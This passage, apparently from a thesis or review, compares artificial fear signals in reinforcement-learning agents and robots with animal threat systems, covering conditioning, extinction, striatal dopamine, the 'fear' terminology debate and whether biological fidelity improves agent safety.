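A permanent memory of harm suits damage that never heals, but after an injury that heals, it could stop an agent from doing things it can safely do again. Mahajan's Oxford thesis treats this as a problem of inference. The brain can't observe the state of an injury directly, so it has to estimate that state from noisy signals and decide how to act in the meantime.

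This can explain why an animal or a person would press or move an injured limb even though it hurts. Testing the limb provides information that may improve many later decisions.

Suppose an animal thinks there is a 50% chance that its leg has healed. Resting the leg does 2 units of harm per day through lost food, while using an injured leg does 10. Without more information, resting is better, and ten days of it does 20 units of harm. Now suppose a brief test does 1 unit of harm through pain and reveals whether the leg has healed. If the leg is still injured, the animal rests and suffers the 20 units anyway. If the leg has healed, the animal suffers no further harm. The expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11, so the test is worthwhile, and it would be as long as the pain did less than 10 units of harm.

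The calculation changes if the animal is 95% sure that the leg is still injured. The test now saves only 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, so it isn't worth doing if the pain it causes is greater than that. If the animal never tests the leg, it gets no evidence that it was wrong and may keep resting long after the leg has healed.

Mahajan uses restricted information of this kind to model how pain can become chronic after an injury. The model complements the fear-avoidance model, a psychological account in which fear of pain leads people to avoid activity, which prolongs the problem. In Mahajan's model, avoidance also keeps the brain from learning that the body has recovered.

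The thesis also applies the idea to robots that repeat the same movements. Such a robot can learn the normal sensor readings for each movement, then detect a fault when the readings differ. A robot that remembers harm would need a similar check after a repair. If an engineer replaces a worn joint, the robot's memories of harm from using the old joint no longer apply, but it would keep avoiding work it can now do. The engineer could clear those memories, or have the robot briefly try each avoided task at low load and update them.

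## How closely artificial fear matches biological threat systems

Many designers of artificial fear take their ideas from the brain. Maass models the trained agents' memory on an animal's conditioned aversion, and Rong and colleagues name two of Brain-SAD's signals after brain chemicals. Researchers can use such comparisons to make three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the artificial signal and the animal's threat system have a similar function, because both keep a body away from avoidable harm. A stronger claim is that they use a similar algorithm, meaning they store similar quantities and update them by similar rules. The strongest claim is that their mechanisms match, with each part of the program corresponding to a particular group of neurons. For example, a smoke detector and a nose can both detect smoke, but they use different algorithms and mechanisms.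 The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished these three levels in his 1982 book *Vision*.

### Threats an animal fears without learning

Unlike an agent with intrinsic fear, which has to crash before it can fear anything, a mouse can fear a predator it has never met. In *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli* (2013), Yilmaz and Meister reported that laboratory mice ran for shelter or froze when a dark disc expanded quickly on a screen above them, resembling a swooping bird. The superior colliculus, a midbrain region that tracks where things are, detects expanding shapes and can trigger escape through the periaqueductal grey, which lies deeper in the midbrain.

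Animals are also wary of things that are new or intense. Part of this wariness depends on the striatum, a large structure that helps the brain select actions, and on dopamine, a chemical that carries learning signals to it. In *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018) found that dopamine activity in the tail, or rear end, of the striatum rose with the novelty and intensity of a stimulus. It didn't encode reward value, which researchers usually link to dopamine. When Menegas and colleagues destroyed the neurons that supply this dopamine, mice avoided novel or intense stimuli less. In *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling*, Siciliano, Mills and Tye (2018) use these findings to propose a model in which striatal dopamine influences behaviour along at least two axes, one for value and one for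 threat.

### Learning quickly, and from others

Rats learn to fear a tone after only a few pairings with a shock. The association forms largely in the amygdala, where signals about the tone and the shock meet. In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP* (2014), Nabavi, Malinow and colleagues tested this by replacing the tone with pulses of light that directly activated the amygdala's sound inputs. The rats learned to fear the pulses. The fear disappeared after the researchers stimulated the same inputs in a pattern that weakens connections between neurons, and returned after they used a pattern that strengthens them.

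Animals can also learn fear by watching others. In 1989, Cook and Mineka showed rhesus monkeys edited videos in which another monkey seemed terrified of a toy snake, a toy crocodile, flowers or a toy rabbit. The observers became afraid of the snake and crocodile but not the flowers or rabbit. Their brains apparently already treated some objects as more likely to be dangerous. In mice that watch another mouse receive shocks, learning fear this way depends on the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain that also responds to an animal's own pain.

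Learned fear spreads to similar things. Lissek and colleagues showed this in 2010 with rings of different sizes, one of which predicted a shock. People startled most at that ring and less at rings that were less similar to it. In people with panic disorder, the response fell off more gradually. The hippocampus, which the brain needs to remember places and events, helps it tell similar situations apart.

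### Defences that change as a threat approaches

In the late 1980s, Fanselow and Lester proposed that an animal's defence depends on how close it is to being attacked. A rat may change its feeding times where predators live, freeze when it notices one, and jump, bite or flee when the predator strikes.

*A competitive inhibitory circuit for selection of active and passive fear responses* (2017) describes how the brain can switch between freezing and fleeing. Fadok, Lüthi and colleagues played mice a tone, then white noise, then gave them a shock. The mice learned to freeze during the tone and flee during the noise. In the central amygdala, which sends commands to the rest of the defence system, neurons that promote freezing and neurons that promote flight inhibit each other, so the animal doesn't try to do both.

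### Extinction and context

If the tone keeps sounding without a shock, the rat gradually stops freezing. This process, called extinction, leaves much of the original memory in place. In 1983, Bouton and King taught rats to fear a tone in one box and extinguished the fear in another. When the rats heard the tone in the first box again, their fear returned. They had apparently learned that the tone was safe in the second box without losing what they had learned in the first. Extinguished fear can also return with time or after an unexpected shock.

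The prefrontal cortex helps suppress extinguished fear, and the hippocampus supplies information about the context. In 1992, Kim and Fanselow gave rats shocks paired with a tone, then damaged the hippocampus a day later. The rats still feared the tone but no longer feared the box where they had received the shocks. When the researchers waited 28 days after training to damage the hippocampus in other rats, those rats still feared the box.

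Avoidance can prevent fear extinction entirely. The review *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* explains that escaping a feared cue brings relief, and that dopamine rises when avoidance turns out better than expected, much as it does after an unexpected reward. If the animal loses little by avoiding the cue, it has no reason to check whether the danger is still there. The artificial agents have the same problem when they keep avoiding a repaired bridge or a healed joint, though they don't need to feel relief to do so.

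### How mice cope with a harmless monster

In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (2025), Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues studied fear in mice without hurting them. Thirsty mice left a shelter to fetch water from an arena. In some sessions, an unfamiliar object that the researchers call a monster stood at the far end. When a mouse crossed an invisible line, the monster charged back and forth with a loud noise until the mouse returned to the shelter.

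All 24 mice crossed the line the first time, but most then failed to reach the water. Over the first day, the mice increasingly turned back before the monster moved. A motionless monster caused little avoidance in mice that had never seen it move, but mice that had seen it charge avoided it in most later trials even when it stood still.

Over the following days, the mice collected more water. But once they crossed the line, they still returned to the shelter faster than in sessions without the monster, even on successful trips. They had learned to get the water but continued to treat the monster as a threat.

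Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the monster charged but not when the mice got water. The rise was larger for a big monster than for a small one, and mice with larger responses avoided the monster more often. To test whether the dopamine caused the avoidance, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues destroyed the neurons that supply it in six mice. These mice got the water from their first trial with the monster onward, and they didn't develop the habit of turning back early. They still hurried home when it charged, so they evidently noticed it. In another test, a drug that raised dopamine in the tail made mice avoid a small monster that most untreated mice tolerated.

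Two types of neuron that respond to dopamine had opposite effects. Mice without D1 neurons in the tail avoided the monster less, while mice without D2 neurons behaved normally on the first day but failed to improve on later days. Overcoming the threat therefore seems to be an active process with its own neurons, not just a weakening of fear.

Hokkaido University's *Beyond threat lies the reward* (2026) describes mice that learned which odours predicted water, an unpleasant puff of air, or nothing. Their dopamine response to the puff was strong at first and declined as they got used to it. When the researchers prevented the decline, the mice adapted more slowly and sought the reward less effectively.

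The other study is a preprint by Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026), *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum supports global and local...*. In the monster task, dopamine in the tail encoded how close the threat was and how the mouse was oriented towards it. Dopamine in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, tracked movement towards the mouse's current goal, whether that was the water or the shelter, and resembled a temporal-difference error. Destroying the neurons behind either signal impaired avoidance, so the brain doesn't simply use one signal for reward and the other for threat.

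The amygdala is only one part of the system that a faithful copy would have to reproduce, because other circuits also influence the balance between approach and avoidance. In *A hypothalamic-thalamostriatal circuit that controls approach-avoidance conflict in rats* (Engelke, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), rats had to choose between approaching food and avoiding a predator threat. Silencing one group of neurons in the thalamus, a relay region in the middle of the brain, shifted the rats towards the food, and activating those neurons suppressed food-seeking.

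### The dispute over the word "fear"

Joseph LeDoux, whose experiments helped establish the amygdala's role in conditioning, argued in *Coming to terms with fear* (2014) that scientists should stop calling the amygdala's circuitry a fear system. In his view, this circuitry detects threats and controls defensive responses, and can do so without any feeling. Conscious fear arises separately, when networks in the cortex interpret what is happening to the person. He therefore prefers the term "threat conditioning" to "fear conditioning".

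Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington replied in 2018 with *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework for fear*. They argue that a single fear system produces the behaviour, the bodily changes and the feeling. They also object that LeDoux's approach measures fear by what people report feeling, and argue that such reports are less reliable than behaviour.

In *The Biology of Fear* (2013), Ralph Adolphs treats fear as a functional state that links a range of threats to a coordinated set of responses. Under this definition, scientists can study fear in an animal without first settling whether the animal is conscious.

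Evidence from people with damage to both amygdalae supports both LeDoux's view and Fanselow's. One woman, known as S.M., showed almost no fear of snakes, spiders or a haunted house, but she panicked when she breathed air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide. Her panic shows that a person can feel intense fear without a working amygdala, which supports LeDoux's separation of the feeling from the amygdala. Her lack of fear in the haunted house suggests that the amygdala normally contributes to the feeling as well as the behaviour, which fits Fanselow's view better.

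As LeDoux uses the word, none of the artificial agents has fear, and "threat signal" would be a more accurate term. As Adolphs uses it, a machine with the right functional organization could have fear. He and David Anderson suggested in 2014 that an emotional state should vary in intensity, be positive or negative, outlast its trigger, and connect many triggers to many responses.

Intrinsic fear varies in intensity and is always negative, but it disappears as soon as the agent leaves the danger zone. Brain-SAD's nervousness lasts a few steps after its trigger ends. In the social robot Maggie, fear changed both the robot's dominant motivation and which values it used to choose actions, but it could only be on or off. These agents meet parts of Adolphs's standard, but even meeting all of it wouldn't show that they felt anything.

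### The artificial methods compared with animals

The table compares six designs with the main features of animal threat systems. "Vicarious conditioning" refers to the Sidewalk agent that learned from examples, and "Pavlovian avoidance" refers to the model with a separate fear system that fades.

| Feature | Intrinsic fear | Vicarious conditioning | SAGE | Brain-SAD | Pavlovian avoidance | Maass's agents |
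|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipates harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only from known work |
| Fears some things before any harm | No | Only what the examples show | Partly, through novelty | Partly, through uncertainty | No | No |
| Learns from few examples | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Learns from others | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Generalises to similar situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
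| Changes its defence as danger nears | No | No | Two stages | Two stages | No | No |
| Keeps its fear through long safe periods | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | No | Yes |
| Learns safety as a second memory, tied to context | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |

The monster task illustrates the second row. No mouse suffered a catastrophe there, so an agent with intrinsic fear would have an empty danger list and would run past the monster. The Pavlovian avoidance model would also learn no fear, because it learns only from punishment. The Sidewalk agent would avoid the monster only if someone had recorded examples of approaching it.

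SAGE might react to the monster's charge, because its world model would fail to predict it, raising curiosity and lowering the limit on acceptable fear. With the settings used earlier to illustrate SAGE (β at 0.7 and a limit between 0.2 and 0.6), fear can reach at most 0.3 if the model predicts no harm. An expert would then take over only if recent curiosity exceeded three-quarters of its range. As the model learned to predict the charge, curiosity would fall and takeovers would become rarer, much as the mice gradually avoided the monster less.

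This comparison is a little unfair, because a mouse's brain probably treats a loud, fast-moving object as bad in itself. If a designer defined being charged at as a punishment, the Pavlovian avoidance model could learn to predict it too. But evolution made the mouse wary of many things, whereas a designer has to specify each one. Lipton and colleagues' catastrophe detector is more like an animal's built-in sense of pain, which responds to harm, than its built-in fear of a looming shape, which starts before any harm occurs.

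The artificial methods reproduce only part of how animals learn fear from others. Sanchez and colleagues note that social animals can reduce one another's fears as well as pass them on, and that young animals trust their parents before they learn from peers. The Sidewalk agent learns what to fear from one fully trusted teacher, and no peer can later reduce its fears. It also never sees another agent's reaction, which was the only evidence available to Cook and Mineka's monkeys. SAGE learns how to drive from an expert, but it learns what to fear from its own records of safety violations.

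SAGE and Brain-SAD each have a normal mode and an emergency mode, which loosely resembles the switch from freezing to flight. But a mouse has several distinct defences, and its response depends partly on where it can escape to. The Pavlovian avoidance model includes only withdrawal, because Mahajan and colleagues left out other fear responses for simplicity.

Intrinsic fear reproduces an animal's anticipation of danger and its long memory, but not extinction. Suppose states on a broken bridge make up 20% of the danger list, and an engineer then repairs the bridge. When safe crossings make up 5% of the safe list, a well-trained fear model still outputs 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8 on the bridge. The output falls to 0.5 only when safe crossings make up 20% of the safe list. By then the agent has blended the old danger and the new safety into one estimate, so it can't recover its earlier caution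 if the repair fails. Rats in Bouton and King's experiment kept both memories and used their surroundings to choose between them.

Only Maass describes a memory with both extinction and recovery. The memory records which activity hurt and how much, but not when, and has no separate record of the context. In the simpler floor-layer simulation, a forgetting rate instead moves the remembered cost of unused activities back to its starting value. This is the reverse of extinction, which requires the animal to encounter the feared thing again without harm.

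### Brain-SAD's account of the brain

The brain's main source of noradrenaline is the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of neurons in the brainstem, and most of its serotonin comes from the raphe nuclei, also in the brainstem. Rong and colleagues mistakenly write that the amygdala releases noradrenaline, which they say makes us nervous, and serotonin, which they say makes us calm. Neurons from both brainstem areas release these chemicals inside the amygdala, which may explain the mistake. The amygdala can also excite the locus coeruleus, so a threat detected by the amygdala can raise noradrenaline elsewhere in the brain.

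Serotonin can make an animal more fearful as well as calmer. In 2016, Marcinkiewcz and colleagues reported that serotonin from the raphe nuclei can increase fear and anxiety in mice by acting on the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a forebrain region with strong connections to the amygdala.

Brain-SAD's model of the striatum has a similar problem. It assigns reward to the D1 pathway and risk avoidance to the D2 pathway, which is a common simplification for much of the striatum. But in the tail of the striatum, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues found that D1 neurons promoted avoidance of a threat and D2 neurons helped mice overcome it. Rong and colleagues also place Brain-SAD's emergency pathway in the striatum, but the real hyperdirect pathway bypasses the striatum and runs from the cortex to the subthalamic nucleus.

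None of these errors makes the car less safe, because the program would run identically with different variable names. It would also run almost identically with one variable fewer. If nervousness and calm use the same settings a and b, then

nervousness − calm ← a × (nervousness − calm) + b × (2 × fear − 1)

The emergency policy takes over when a running average of recent fear exceeds 0.5. The full version is more flexible because it learns separate settings, weights and an offset, but it still only compares two running averages of the same signal. An engineer might well have added such smoothing to stop the car from switching back and forth between policies, without thinking of brain chemistry.

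### Similar in function, less so in algorithm

All six designs share at least part of the function of animal fear, since each is meant to steer an agent away from harm. Maass gives a clinical example of that function failing. People with Charcot arthropathy, who have lost feeling in a joint, keep putting weight on it after an injury, whereas people with normal sensation protect an injured joint for decades.

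The Pavlovian avoidance model offers the best case that artificial fear can use an algorithm similar to the biological one. Mahajan and colleagues cite studies in which the model's measure of surprise tracked people's skin conductance and amygdala activity during fear learning. The model also stores the threat separately from the weight that controls how much the threat influences behavior. This could let an agent act despite a threat it still remembers, as the mice did with the monster. However, safe visits soon weaken the model's memory of the threat as well.

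The model also starts without any fear of new things. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the tail of the striatum may give a novel stimulus a negative value before the animal has learned anything about it. The model could include this by starting each unfamiliar state with some expected punishment.

Intrinsic fear is less similar. Its output rises as the agent nears a catastrophe, and dopamine in the tail of the striatum also reflects how close a threat is. But the artificial signal predicts a particular outcome, while the dopamine signal responds to what the mouse is sensing. Intrinsic fear changes only what the agent learns, whereas dopamine in the tail immediately increased the activity of D1 neurons and also strengthened their later responses to new stimuli. An agent that combined a learned penalty with an immediate override, as SAGE does, would be closer to the mouse in this respect.

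None of the designs has been shown to work by a mechanism similar to that of a biological threat system. A neural network that predicts collisions and an amygdala both respond to danger, but that doesn't show that they work the same way. Researchers would need evidence that the parts match in function, for instance that removing a component from the agent changes its behaviour as damage to the matching brain region changes an animal's. If Brain-SAD's two signals corresponded to noradrenaline and serotonin, raising or lowering the signals should have effects like those of raising or lowering the chemicals in animals.

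### Which biological features improve an agent

A biological feature is more than a label if an agent does better with it than with the simplest engineering alternative. Lasting memory has the strongest evidence by this test. Maass's trained fleet lost far fewer machines when the machines could remember an incident, although memory made the care robot perform worse. Fear that fades with uncertainty helped the Pavlovian avoidance agent find a goal that had moved, at least compared with constant strong fear. Learning from examples helped the Sidewalk agent survive longer, though it hardly ever finished its task.

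Some evidence suggests that anticipation helps too. Imagining futures reduced Brain-SAD's collisions, but only compared with choosing between its policies at random. A separate memory for punishment improved MaxPain's performance and safety, but nobody has isolated its effect in intrinsic fear.

Other features have no such evidence. Hu and colleagues didn't test SAGE's curiosity rule separately. Comparing the Sidewalk agent's threshold to anxiety disorders describes the agent's behaviour but doesn't improve it. Brain-SAD's "noradrenaline" and "serotonin" add nothing that a running average wouldn't.

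Some features that seem useful in animals remain largely untried. None of the six designs keeps an unchanged memory of a threat alongside a separate memory of the places where that threat is safe. A delivery robot could use a similar pair of memories to learn that an icy path is safe with winter tyres and become cautious again when someone changes them. The only addition needed is a second estimate that depends on the robot's equipment and surroundings, so its designer would not have to model the hippocampus.

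### Why an agent doesn't need a faithful copy

A designer who wants a safe agent has little reason to copy the brain closely. Shields and safety critics prevent accidents without any biological analogy, and some shields have mathematical guarantees that animal fear can't provide. A car can calculate how hard to brake from its speed and its distance to an obstacle, whereas an animal has to rely on quick, approximate cues because it can't do that calculation explicitly.

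Some animal defences would be dangerous in a machine. A mouse that freezes is harder for a hawk to see, but a car that stopped suddenly in a motorway lane could cause a crash. Animal threat systems also produce phobias and panic attacks. Animals may have evolved to have many false alarms because missing one predator can be fatal, but a delivery robot that refused half its trips because of false alarms would be of little use.

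An animal's fear mostly protects the animal itself, but much of the harm a self-driving car can do falls on other people. A car with a faithful copy of a mouse's fear might swerve into a pedestrian to avoid a lorry. Its designers have to decide how to weigh harm to others, and the biology of fear gives them little help.

The main argument for copying biology is that animals have solved problems that engineers still find hard, such as learning about danger with only one body and very few mistakes. But designers can use these solutions without copying the anatomy or knowing it in detail. For example, the monster experiment suggests that an agent should be wary of intense, unfamiliar things before they hurt it, and that it should be able to overcome a threat without forgetting it. Engineers can build and test both ideas without modeling D2 neurons.

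Fidelity matters much more when researchers use an artificial agent to explain people. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that anxiety and chronic pain may come from a failure to reduce fear when the world becomes predictable, rather than from a fear system that is always too strong. The two explanations could call for different treatments, so a model that produces the right behaviour by the wrong algorithm could lead a therapist to treat the wrong problem, even though it might still work well in a robot.
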